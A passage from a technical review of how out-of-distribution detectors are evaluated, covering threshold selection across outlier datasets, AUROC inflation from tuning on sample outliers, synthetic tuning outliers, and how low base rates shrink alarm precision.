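The scaling problem is the most serious of these. Many detectors produce distances with no natural upper limit, so the result depends partly on how those distances are rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. This also weakens the case for rewarding separation. An operator who sets the threshold to flag 5 percent of in-distribution inputs will flag the same inputs however the scale is stretched. A wide gap helps only if new kinds of outlier tend to fall on the far side of it, and the width of the gap is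 not evidence that they will. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether better separation makes detection more robust. Some applied work uses AUTC, including *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), which concerns arc welding.

### One threshold for three outlier datasets

The more useful part of their paper is its advice to report misses and false alarms at a single threshold, chosen without using the test outliers and applied to every outlier dataset.

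They tried this with two detectors for CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process). SNGP changes the network so that its features preserve distances between inputs, and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. The test outliers came from Tiny ImageNet, SVHN and LSUN (photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches).

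Each detector had two thresholds that an operator could have chosen. The first flagged 5 percent of CIFAR-10 images. The second was set using CIFAR-100 images as outliers, at the point where the share of CIFAR-100 images the detector missed equaled the share of CIFAR-10 images it wrongly flagged. CIFAR-100 was used only for this tuning.

| Detector and source of threshold | False alarms | Tiny ImageNet missed | LSUN missed | SVHN missed |
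|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, CIFAR-10 alone | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| ODIN, CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, CIFAR-10 alone | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SNGP, CIFAR-100 | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

An ODIN threshold that gives 5 percent false alarms misses one in 23 Tiny ImageNet images and half of the house-number images in SVHN. A benchmark that resets the threshold for each dataset makes this difference look much smaller. If each threshold is set so that the miss and false alarm rates are equal, both rates are 4.7 percent for Tiny ImageNet and 18.5 percent for SVHN. But the SVHN threshold flags nearly four times as many ordinary images as the Tiny ImageNet threshold, and an operator can't choose between them without knowing which kind of outlier will appear.

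ODIN's AUROC was 89.9 percent on SVHN and 99.1 percent on Tiny ImageNet. These figures show that SVHN is harder for ODIN, but a reader probably wouldn't guess from them that ODIN accepts half of the SVHN images as in-distribution.

Setting the threshold on CIFAR-100 reduced ODIN's misses on SVHN from 50.9 to 17.0 percent, but ODIN then flagged almost a fifth of all ordinary images. Because of how the threshold was set, ODIN also missed 19.6 percent of CIFAR-100, so the tuning outliers were harder to catch than any of the test sets. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had picked CIFAR-100 because it looks more like CIFAR-10 than the others do. Tuning on hard outliers is a sensible precaution, but later outliers could be even harder to catch.

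SNGP did better overall. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, it missed no more than 14.1 percent of the outliers in any dataset. It did worst on Tiny ImageNet, the dataset ODIN handled best, so one detector's results would have been a poor guide to the other's.

The experiment gives little support for AUTC. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP had a better AUTC than ODIN (26.4 percent against 33.6), but at 5 percent false alarms it missed more than three times as many outliers. For each detector, AUTC and AUROC ranked the three datasets in the same order of difficulty. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues correctly observe that moving the threshold changed the miss rate most on the dataset with the highest AUTC, but that dataset also had the lowest AUROC.

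### Choosing on one dataset, scoring on another

The idea of setting a threshold on one outlier dataset and testing on another is older. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, made it into a full procedure called OD-test, which uses three datasets instead of two:

1. Take a source dataset, D_s, and train the method on its training images. This gives a family of possible detectors. For maximum softmax probability, the family is one trained classifier combined with every possible threshold.
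2. Take an outlier dataset, D_v, and choose the member of the family that best separates held-out D_s images from D_v.
3. Freeze that choice. Take another outlier dataset, D_t, and measure how accurately the detector separates the D_s test images from D_t.
4. Repeat for every compatible D_v and D_t, and average the accuracies.

Shafaei and colleagues used six source datasets, ranging from MNIST's small grey images of handwritten digits to STL10's 96-by-96-pixel colour photographs. They tested each method on 308 triplets of datasets and compared the results with the usual two-dataset test on 46 pairs.

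A direct classifier, an ordinary network trained to tell D_s from D_v, had the largest drop in accuracy. It was almost always right on new images from those two datasets, but averaged 68 percent on a third dataset, where guessing would get 50. It had learned the difference between two particular datasets, which was of limited use for recognising another. The two-dataset test generally overestimated methods more when they had more freedom in step 2, so methods that only chose a threshold dropped less.

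No method did well on realistic images. ODIN was the best on the larger and more varied image sets, but its average accuracy was below 80 percent. Some simple methods did surprisingly well compared with elaborate ones. One of them, which compares an image's raw pixels with those of its nearest training image, beat both maximum softmax probability and an ensemble of five networks on average, though its accuracy fell close to chance on the more complex photographs. Networks with higher classification accuracy were not better at detecting outliers.

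These accuracies assume that half of the inputs are outliers. Shafaei and colleagues chose this mix so that no method could gain by always giving the more common answer, and left other mixes to practitioners. With a 50/50 mix, accuracy is the average of the share of outliers caught and the share of ordinary inputs accepted. An accuracy of 68 percent could mean that a detector accepts every ordinary input and catches 36 percent of outliers, or that it gets 68 percent of each right. In a system where outliers are rare, the second detector would be much less accurate than the first, because it rejects 32 percent of ordinary inputs.

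The averages also include some choices that a careful practitioner wouldn't make. Two of the outlier sets were random noise, so in about a quarter of the triplets the threshold came from comparing real images with noise. A threshold that rejects noise may be far too lenient for photographs. Shafaei and colleagues advise using as varied a tuning set as possible, so their averages may be lower than good practice could achieve with the same methods.

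The numbers in both papers are now mainly of historical interest because they come from older networks and detectors, but later work has supported the papers' main points. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* also holds out whole outlier datasets, on 17 more recent networks, and again finds that flexible fits lose much of their apparent advantage. It also finds that choosing a single constant in the score on a separate validation dataset did not inflate AUROC, which supports the common practice of tuning one number on one designated dataset. However, a trustworthy AUROC doesn't guarantee a low miss rate at any particular threshold.

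*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) gives an extreme example of a threshold that fails on new data. For a score based on maximum cosine similarity, a threshold that accepted 95 percent of ImageNet images also accepted between 93.7 and 99.3 percent of the images in the outlier datasets that researchers traditionally pair with ImageNet. Accepting 95 percent of images at random would have worked about as well.

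### What in-distribution data can and cannot fix

The threshold can be set using only in-distribution data. No information about the test outliers can then leak into it, and an operator can set it the same way.

Choosing the threshold in advance works well for controlling false alarms. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) sets the novelty threshold of a robot's safety system using conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods for turning scores into guarantees. The threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest of N scores from in-distribution inputs that were not used in training, where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Any input that scores above the threshold raises an alarm. With 999 scores and α = 5 percent, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. A new in-distribution input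 is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and only 50 of those are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent.

This guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, so the actual false-alarm rate for a particular sample may be higher than guaranteed. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, give the distribution of this rate. Its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points for the example with 999 scores, and about 2.2 with 99 scores. They checked the theory by calibrating on 53 separate sets of 10,000 SVHN images, and the actual rates varied as predicted. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) works out how many calibration examples are enough to keep the rate below a limit with high probability. These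 results assume that ordinary inputs in deployment come from the same source as the calibration data, so the false-alarm rate may change if, for example, a hospital buys a new camera.

The rule puts no limit on misses. For the idealised detector whose in-distribution scores follow a standard normal distribution, a threshold of 1.645 gives 5 percent false alarms whatever the outliers are like. If outlier scores have the same spread, the detector misses 1 percent of them when their mean is 4, 25 percent when it is 2.33, 74 percent when it is 1, and 95 percent when it is 0, the same as for ordinary inputs. The calibration data are identical in all four cases, so the operator cannot use them to determine which case applies. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) likewise states that the method controls false positives, while success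 at flagging outliers depends on the score.

A better score can't remove this uncertainty without some assumption about the outliers. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that under several sets of conditions no algorithm can learn to detect outliers reliably. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible when some inputs could have come from either distribution, but gives a working detector for outliers that lie at least a fixed distance from in-distribution inputs. In-distribution data can't show whether real outliers keep that distance.

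The resulting miss rates are often high in benchmarks. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports that thresholds accepting 95 percent of in-distribution inputs missed 60 to 96 percent of outliers in the OpenOOD benchmark. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports miss rates of 32 to 91 percent for CIFAR-10 in the same benchmark.

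DeVries and Taylor used a classifier's mistakes on held-out in-distribution images as stand-ins for outliers, and chose the threshold that best separated mistakes from correct answers. They tested this with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and pooled outliers from Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and another set of scenes. Compared with a threshold calibrated on real outliers, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 points for maximum softmax probability, and by 0.9 to 1.8 points for a confidence score they trained the network to produce. The threshold based on mistakes always raised more alarms than the calibrated one.

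That is a good result for a method that needs no outliers, but it depends on outliers scoring roughly like the classifier's mistakes, and a pooled miss rate can hide those that don't. In another of their tests, with SVHN as the in-distribution data and a threshold that accepted 95 percent of it, maximum softmax probability missed 12.2 percent of the pooled outliers. Within that pool, it missed 28.3 percent of the LSUN pictures cropped to size but only 6.0 percent of those shrunk to size.

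Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold after deployment. In Vishwakarma and colleagues' system, an expert checks every input that raises an alarm and a random sample of those that don't. If the sample is one in five, each missed outlier found in it counts as five. The system uses these labels to estimate the miss rate at each possible threshold and adds a margin for error. It then picks the threshold that raises the fewest alarms while keeping the estimate plus the margin below a limit such as 5 percent.

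At first there are too few labelled outliers for any threshold to qualify, so the expert has to check every input. Their bound on this wait has a main term proportional to 1/(γα²), where γ is the base rate of outliers and α is now the tolerable miss rate. Halving the tolerable miss rate therefore roughly quadruples the wait, and making outliers ten times rarer lengthens it at least tenfold. In their simulated data, 20 percent of inputs were outliers, which shortens the wait but is a higher rate than in many real systems.

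The guarantee also assumes that the outliers stay the same. Yamada and colleagues tested this assumption on their system, which adjusts the score as well as the threshold. After 50,000 inputs, they replaced easy outliers such as digits and textures with harder ones from CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Places365. The miss rate rose above the 5 percent limit until the system had collected enough of the new outliers to adapt. When they switched from hard outliers to easy ones, the miss rate stayed below the limit.

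## How fitting a detector on sample outliers inflates its score

Changing the threshold moves a detector to another point on the same ROC curve. Most detectors also have settings that change the novelty scores themselves, which can reorder the inputs and so change the curve and its AUROC. Researchers often choose these settings by trying them on tuning outliers, so information about the test outliers can leak into AUROC even though AUROC needs no threshold.

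### What there is to tune

Liang and colleagues tried ten values for ODIN's temperature and 21 for its perturbation size. For each outlier dataset, they kept the combination that missed the fewest tuning images at a 5 percent false alarm rate. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues also has a perturbation size, and it computes a weighted sum of distances from several network layers. Lee and colleagues fitted the weights by logistic regression on tuning images.

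On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN only with these additions. With the final layer alone and no perturbation, it had an AUROC of 93.9 percent and caught 54.5 percent of SVHN's house numbers at a 5 percent false alarm rate, compared with 96.7 and 86.6 percent for ODIN. With both additions, the Mahalanobis detector reached 99.1 and 96.4 percent.

The choice of a single parameter can change a detector's score a great deal. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose FOLD, a detector that divides an image's feature vector by its length raised to a power α. An α of 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and an α of 1 removes all information about its length. On CIFAR-10, an α of 1 gave an AUROC of 92.5 percent, compared with 89.7 for an α of 0. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, an α of 1 gave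 only 62.2 percent, while a value between 0 and 1 gave 88.7.

Liang and colleagues tuned their detector separately for each test dataset, though they wrote that the choice of tuning outliers "appears to be unimportant". Lee and colleagues objected that in many applications nobody can know the outliers in advance. According to Park and colleagues, some earlier studies even tuned on the test images. Benchmarks such as OpenOOD now reserve a separate set of outliers for tuning.

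### Measuring the inflation

A detector that does well on held-back images from its tuning dataset may have learned to recognise that dataset rather than novelty. Donghoon Lee and Shinjin Kang measure how much this inflates AUROC in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*. They split the in-distribution test images into halves A and B, and each outlier dataset t into halves t₁ and t₂. If s(X) is the score they get by fitting on the images X, the two protocols are:

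- Within: w(t) = AUROC of s(A and t₁), measured on B and t₂
- Hold-out: h(t) = AUROC of s(A and u₁ for every other dataset u), measured on B and t₂

Both protocols use the same test images and the same in-distribution images for fitting, and differ only in the source of the tuning outliers. The inflation is the average of w(t) − h(t) over all outlier datasets, in AUROC points.

They ran this on 11 public ImageNet networks with five outlier datasets, and on six CIFAR-100 architectures, each trained three times, with six outlier datasets. They also needed a reference score with nothing to tune. Theirs, VarRatio, uses the squared Mahalanobis distances d₁, …, d_C from an image to the C class averages:

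VarRatio = log(smallest distance) − log(variance of the distances).

It is high when even the nearest class is far away, and when all the classes are about equally far. In-distribution data are enough to compute it.

The fits ranged from a single constant to a neural network. The linear fits were weighted sums with a penalty on large weights. Some fits used 13 summary measures, such as the distance to the nearest class and the gap between the two largest logits, and others used the network's whole feature vector. The table gives average AUROCs in percent.

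| What the fit uses | Fitted numbers | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Smallest distance and variance | 1 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| 13 measures, linear | 13 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| 13 measures, neural network | 140,000 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 87.6 | 79.8 |
| All features, linear | one per feature | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |
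| All features, neural network | 660,000 | 99.1 | 91.4 | 94.2 | 74.5 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features appears to gain 9.8 points over VarRatio, but the gain is only 2.5 points on an outlier dataset it wasn't fitted on. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1, so anyone who chose this detector for its score of 94.5 percent would have done better with VarRatio, which isn't fitted on outliers.

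The gap between the two protocols is wider at a fixed threshold. With 5 percent false alarms, the linear fit on all features missed 5.0 percent of ImageNet outliers under the within protocol and 35.3 percent under the hold-out protocol. On CIFAR-100 it missed 26.2 and 79.8 percent, respectively. VarRatio missed 41.7 percent on ImageNet and 72.7 percent on CIFAR-100, so fitting on outliers still helped somewhat on ImageNet under the hold-out protocol.

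The inflation also varied by dataset. For the same linear fit on ImageNet, it was 2.8 points on OpenImage-O, a varied collection of web photographs, and 15.1 points on SSB-hard, whose classes most resemble ImageNet's. However, SSB-hard supplies more than half of all the outlier images, so holding it out also leaves the fit with much less data.

### What the fit learns instead of novelty

Overfitting in the usual sense explains little of the inflation. Lee and Kang kept the 13 measures fixed and enlarged the network that combined them from 13 to 540,000 parameters. The inflation rose from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the hold-out AUROC fell only from 90.2 to 89.8 percent. When they kept 13 parameters but replaced the measures with 13 random mixtures of the features, the inflation was 10.9 points.

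The important difference was whether the input showed which classes an image resembled. The experiment compared a list of an image's distances to every class, in a fixed class order, with the same list sorted from smallest to largest. Suppose one image has distances of 2, 7 and 9 to cat, dog and truck, and another has distances of 9, 2 and 7. Both sorted lists are 2, 7, 9, so a detector fitted on them can use how close the nearest class is, but not which class it is. If the images in one outlier dataset tend to lie near trucks, only a detector fitted on the unsorted lists can exploit that.

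The sorted and unsorted lists contained the same numbers, including the squared length of the feature vector, and Lee and Kang fitted both in the same way. On ImageNet, the inflation was 3.1 points for the sorted list and 8.3 for the unsorted one. On CIFAR-100, it was 6.8 and 16.8. Inflation was higher for the unsorted list on all 17 networks.

Less inflation doesn't always mean a better detector. Under the hold-out protocol, the unsorted list had a slightly higher AUROC than the sorted one on ImageNet (90.1 percent versus 88.9) but a lower one on CIFAR-100 (76.1 versus 80.0). For one CIFAR-100 architecture, DenseNet, leaving the list unsorted raised the score by 4.6 points under the within protocol and lowered it by 13.5 points under the hold-out protocol.

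Lee and Kang derive a formula for the inflation for linear fits. Let Δ_t, the displacement of dataset t, be its average feature vector minus the average in-distribution feature vector. A linear score measures how far each image lies along some direction. Its separation, d′, is the gap between the average outlier and in-distribution scores, in standard deviations.

If outliers and in-distribution images have the same spread, the best direction for dataset t follows Δ_t, and the separation is the displacement's length, ‖Δ_t‖. A fit on the other datasets follows their average displacement, which lies at some angle θ_t to Δ_t. Its separation on dataset t is only ‖Δ_t‖ cos θ_t. Subtracting gives

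d′(within) − d′(hold-out) = ‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t),

where lengths and angles allow for the spread of the features, as Mahalanobis distance does.

If the displacement has length 3 and scores are normally distributed, AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), so the within protocol gives 98.3 percent. The hold-out separation is 2.7 if cos θ is 0.9, which gives an AUROC of 97.2 percent, but only 1.2 if cos θ is 0.4, which gives 80.2 percent. These cosines are close to the averages that Lee and Kang measured on ImageNet, 0.91 for inputs that don't show which class is which and 0.42 for inputs that do. When the class labels are hidden, different outlier datasets look novel in much the same way, so a detector fitted on some of them also works on others.

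Across 274 combinations of input and ImageNet network, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.975 with the measured inflation, which Lee and Kang converted from AUROC to the d′ scale. A researcher can compute both factors from the tuning data without running the hold-out protocol. But the angle is between one benchmark dataset and the others, and the angle to the outliers a deployed detector will encounter remains unknown.

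Tuning on more varied outliers reduces the inflation. When Lee and Kang increased the number of tuning datasets from one to four on ImageNet, the inflation for the unsorted list fell from 13.7 to 8.3 points. On CIFAR-100, going from one to five reduced it from 25.9 to 16.8. The inflation was still falling when they ran out of datasets, which supports Shafaei and colleagues' advice to tune on as varied a set as possible.

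### When tuning one constant is safe

The most common practice is much milder than these fits. A researcher picks one constant on a dataset that the benchmark designates for validation, then uses it for every test dataset. Lee and Kang tried this with the score

smallest distance − α × variance of the distances,

choosing α from 26 values. The average inflation was −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, and no ImageNet network moved by more than 0.28 points in either direction. When they chose the constant separately for each test dataset, the inflation was 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

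The designated datasets, OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100, are also among the reported test datasets. So for one of the five ImageNet test datasets and one of the six for CIFAR-100, the constant was tuned on other images from the same source. This should increase the inflation, which makes an average near zero more convincing. However, the hold-out version chose its constant on several datasets rather than one, which may have given it a small advantage on the rest. That advantage could offset a little leakage on the designated dataset and still leave an average of zero. Leaving the designated dataset out of the average would resolve this uncertainty.

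The result also covers only one constant in one score, and some detectors have several settings. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several leading detectors on different outlier datasets from OpenOOD and compared FPR95 on each test dataset. The results varied enough with the choice of tuning outliers to change the ranking of the detectors. A published ranking may therefore partly reflect which tuning outliers the benchmark's designers picked.

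### Simulating outliers

One way to avoid that choice is to make the tuning outliers artificially. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on random noise, averages of two in-distribution images, and images cut into 16 patches and shuffled. This did little for ODIN, which in their main experiments had the same AUROC and FPR95 as a detector that simply takes the largest logit, on all three in-distribution datasets. In their version of ODIN, temperature can't change the order of the scores, so the tuning probably settled on a perturbation of zero.

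Mondal and colleagues use real photographs from the training data instead:

1. Remove M randomly chosen classes from the training data and train a new classifier on the rest.
2. Treat images from the removed classes as outliers and images from the remaining classes as in-distribution.
3. Repeat this with other random choices of classes, and find the detector settings with the highest average AUROC.
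4. Do the same for several values of M, and keep the one whose settings score best on freshly drawn samples.
5. Use those settings with the original classifier, which was trained on every class.

For CIFAR-10, they removed between one and five classes, with ten random draws for each number, so they had to train 50 extra classifiers. One of these might be trained without horses or ships, and the detector would then be tuned to separate horses and ships from the other eight classes.

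They compared this with two kinds of artificial outlier: Gaussian noise, in which every pixel is random, and adversarial perturbation, which shifts every pixel of an ordinary image by a small fixed amount in whichever direction increases the classifier's error.

They tested five detectors, three of which have one setting each. ReAct's is the level at which it caps the network's internal activations, ASH's is how many of the largest activations it keeps, and the nearest-neighbour detector's is k. VRA has three settings, for suppressing low activations, raising middling ones and capping high ones. PLF has seven, which define a more general curve made of straight segments. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over each benchmark's outlier datasets.

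| Detector (settings) | CIFAR-100: noise | CIFAR-100: adversarial | CIFAR-100: held-out classes | ImageNet: noise | ImageNet: adversarial | ImageNet: held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (1) | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
| ASH (1) | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Nearest neighbours (1) | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 71.4 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| VRA (3) | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 85.2 |
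| PLF (7) | 67.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 86.4 |

Tuning on held-out classes instead of noise helped VRA and PLF most, since they have the most settings and so the most opportunity to fit the peculiarities of noise. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, PLF's AUROC on handwritten digits was 51.8 percent after tuning on noise, close to chance, and 78.7 percent after tuning on held-out classes. The nearest-neighbour detector has only one setting, k, but choosing it on noise still lowered the detector's score by 11 points on ImageNet. Tuning on adversarial images gave scores more than 10 points higher than tuning on noise in three of the ten comparisons: VRA and PLF on CIFAR-100, and nearest neighbours on ImageNet. In the other seven, the two were within 2.5 points, and noise was ahead for ReAct and PLF on ImageNet. For ASH, adversarial images also gave slightly higher scores than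 held-out classes.

Tuning on noise sometimes worked better than tuning on held-out classes. On ImageNet, PLF scored higher on textures after tuning on noise (95.4 percent compared with 90.3), but much lower on SSB-hard (64.5 compared with 73.8). VRA showed the same pattern. Noise looks more like a texture than like an unfamiliar animal, so this may be another case where settings work best on outliers similar to those used for tuning. Mondal and colleagues write that their method was best for PLF on all five outlier datasets for this network, but in their table it is best on only three.

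### What held-out classes still assume

Mondal and colleagues argue that held-out classes are a demanding test because they lie close to the training data. They expect settings that work on these near outliers to work on far ones too. Their comparison with OpenOOD's reserved outliers only partly supports this. Across five detectors and two ImageNet benchmarks, tuning on held-out classes instead of the reserved outliers gave a higher AUROC on near outliers in eight of ten cases, but a lower AUROC on far outliers in all ten. The largest drop was for PLF on the full ImageNet, from 95.3 to 91.9 percent. Some of this difference may arise because tuning on the reserved outliers inflates the far scores, since those outliers come from OpenImage-O, one of the three far test datasets.

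Their rule for choosing M also has a weakness, because it compares AUROCs from different tasks, and a high AUROC may only mean that the removed classes were easy to detect. On ImageNet-200, the rule led to removing ten classes for ASH and PLF, which gave the lowest average AUROC on the real test outliers of the four options. The average was only about 0.9 points lower for each detector than when 30 classes were removed.

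Lee and Kang tried using held-out classes to choose the constant in their score. On CIFAR-100, the result was worse than the untuned VarRatio, and the chosen constant varied by a factor of about ten depending on which classes they removed. Mondal and colleagues average over many random choices, which should make the result more stable, but the average could still be the wrong setting for outliers from other sources.

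Training dozens of extra classifiers also takes a lot of compute, and Mondal and colleagues list large language models among the cases where it could be impractical. Park and colleagues avoid this training with a method called AutoFOLD. They take the classifier's output for a familiar image, delete the logit of the correct class, and treat the result as an outlier. They then choose the α that best separates the altered outputs from the originals.

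On CIFAR-10, tuning on altered images worked as well as tuning on real outliers, but on CIFAR-100 the AUROC fell from 81.9 to 79.8 percent. Averaged over four benchmarks, FOLD's AUROC fell from 87.2 to 86.2 percent, which removed its lead over the nearest-neighbour detector, itself tuned on reserved outliers. An altered image keeps the feature vector of a familiar one, including its length, so it can't show whether real outliers have unusually long or short vectors, and α should depend partly on that.

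Held-out classes have new feature vectors, but they come from the same dataset as the familiar images. The same people collected them in the same way, usually at the same resolution and in a similar style. Tuning on them assumes that future outliers will mostly be new kinds of object in otherwise familiar pictures. Holding out the horse class can show how a detector handles an unknown animal, but it offers little evidence about how it handles images from a faulty camera, night-time scenes or scanned documents.

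## What an alarm is worth when novel inputs are rare

In the worked test on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 72 percent of the images were outliers (house numbers from SVHN), and precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 94.4 percent. If outliers had made up only 1 percent of the images, the same detector at the same threshold would have had a precision of 6 percent. Tuning can improve a detector's true-positive and false-positive rates, but precision also depends on how common outliers are.

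### Precision at any base rate

Let π be the base rate, the share of inputs in deployment that are outliers. Out of N inputs, πN are outliers, and the detector flags πN × TPR of them. The other (1 − π)N inputs are in-distribution, and it flags (1 − π)N × FPR of those. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms cancels N and gives

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

This is Bayes' rule applied to an alarm. The table uses a strong detector, with a TPR of 95 percent and an FPR of 5 percent. Its AUROC would be 99 percent if its scores followed two normal distributions of equal spread.

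| Base rate | Real alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Precision | FPR at which half of all alarms are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% | 10.6% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% | 0.96% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 0.095% |

The last column comes from setting the numbers of real and false alarms equal, which gives FPR = TPR × π / (1 − π). When outliers are rare, the FPR has to be slightly below the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, the idealised detector with an AUROC of 95 percent would need a threshold so high that it caught only about 7 percent of outliers before half of its alarms were real.

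Catching more outliers hardly improves precision. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, raising the TPR from 95 to 100 percent would raise precision from 1.87 to 1.96 percent, while cutting the FPR from 5 to 0.5 percent would raise it to 16 percent. The ratio of real to false alarms is π/(1 − π) times TPR/FPR, where π is the base rate. A TPR above 50 percent cannot double, but the FPR can keep falling by factors of ten.

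### An argument from intrusion detection

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event is. Axelsson applied this idea to software that detects computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a network with a couple of dozen users and a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records belonged to an intrusion.

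Even a detector that caught every intrusion would then need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70 percent of intrusions at that FPR, 58 percent of its alarms would be real. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, which would look excellent in an image benchmark, only about 2 percent would be real even if it caught every intrusion. Several of the systems whose published results Axelsson reviewed, including all the anomaly detectors, had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few others, mostly built to recognise known attacks, came close to what he required.

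He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, and he found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. He relied instead on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

Erbacher (2022) returned to the problem in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and found that false-positive rates had improved about tenfold at best, while data volume had grown by more. He also found that security papers use "false alarm rate" for different quantities. Some divide the false alarms by all harmless events, which gives the FPR. Others divide them by all alarms, which gives 100 percent minus the precision, and others report the share of attacks that the detector missed. For the detector in the table at a base rate of 0.1 percent,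 the first is 5 percent and the second is 98 percent.

### Detectors measured at several base rates

The formula is simple enough that few researchers check it against real data. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) did so in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, using a detector that looked for official economic announcements by scanning the price of a stock-index future for sudden moves. They ran it on three sets of dates and could check its detections against the official release times, which were an independent list of right answers.

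| Dates searched | Candidate dates | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve's meeting calendar | 140 | 100% | 100% |
| First Friday of each month | 200 | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 1,569 | 10.5% | 18.3% |

The formula predicted a precision of 17.7 percent on the third set, whereas averaging the first two precisions would have given about 95.5 percent. The detector had always had a bug, a missing scaling factor that made it fire on about 36 percent of ordinary dates. The first two tests could hardly reveal this because nearly all their inputs were real events, so nearly every alarm was correct. The prediction needed a separate TPR for each set of dates, since the detector caught 90 percent of the Federal Reserve's announcements but only about two thirds of the others. A TPR measured on one kind of outlier may not hold for another, even when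 the FPR does.

Two detectors with the same accuracy on a balanced test can also differ greatly in precision when the events are rare. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested detectors of AI-generated images on 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic faces. A single detector and an ensemble of several each classified 94.7 percent of the pictures correctly. The single detector had an FPR of 0.7 percent and a TPR of 90.1 percent, while the ensemble had 6.6 and 96.0 percent. If 1 percent of pictures were synthetic, the single detector's precision would be 56.5 percent and the ensemble's 12.8 percent. At 0.1 percent, they would be 11.4 and 1.4 percent. The FPRs and TPRs may not hold for other pictures, because Singh and colleagues later found that the real and synthetic files had different compression settings, which a detector could have exploited.

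Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for silent failures, in which an AI agent stops before finishing its task but reports no error. The agents served simulated customers of an airline and a retailer, and the final state of the company's database showed whether each run had succeeded. The detector combined three signs of trouble: tool errors, text unlike that of successful runs, and unusual internal activations (the numbers the agent's network computes before each action). It used only successful runs to learn what was normal and set its threshold.

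Of the 165 test runs, 144 (87 percent) failed. With the threshold set to flag 10 percent of successful runs, the detector caught 63.2 percent of failures, and its precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 97.8 percent. Naagarajan and Streif then calculated precision at more realistic failure rates. It would be 25 percent if 5 percent of runs failed, and 6 percent if 1 percent failed. A stricter threshold, set to flag 5 percent of successful runs, would raise these figures to 38 and 10 percent.

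These figures are less certain than they look, because false alarms can only occur in successful runs and only 21 runs succeeded. The reported precision of 97.8 percent corresponds to 91 real alarms and two false ones. With two false alarms in 21 successful runs, the true FPR could plausibly be from about 1 to 30 percent. At a 5 percent failure rate, precision would then range from about 74 percent down to 10 percent. A test set made up mostly of failures is poorly suited to measuring false alarms, even if it has many runs in total.

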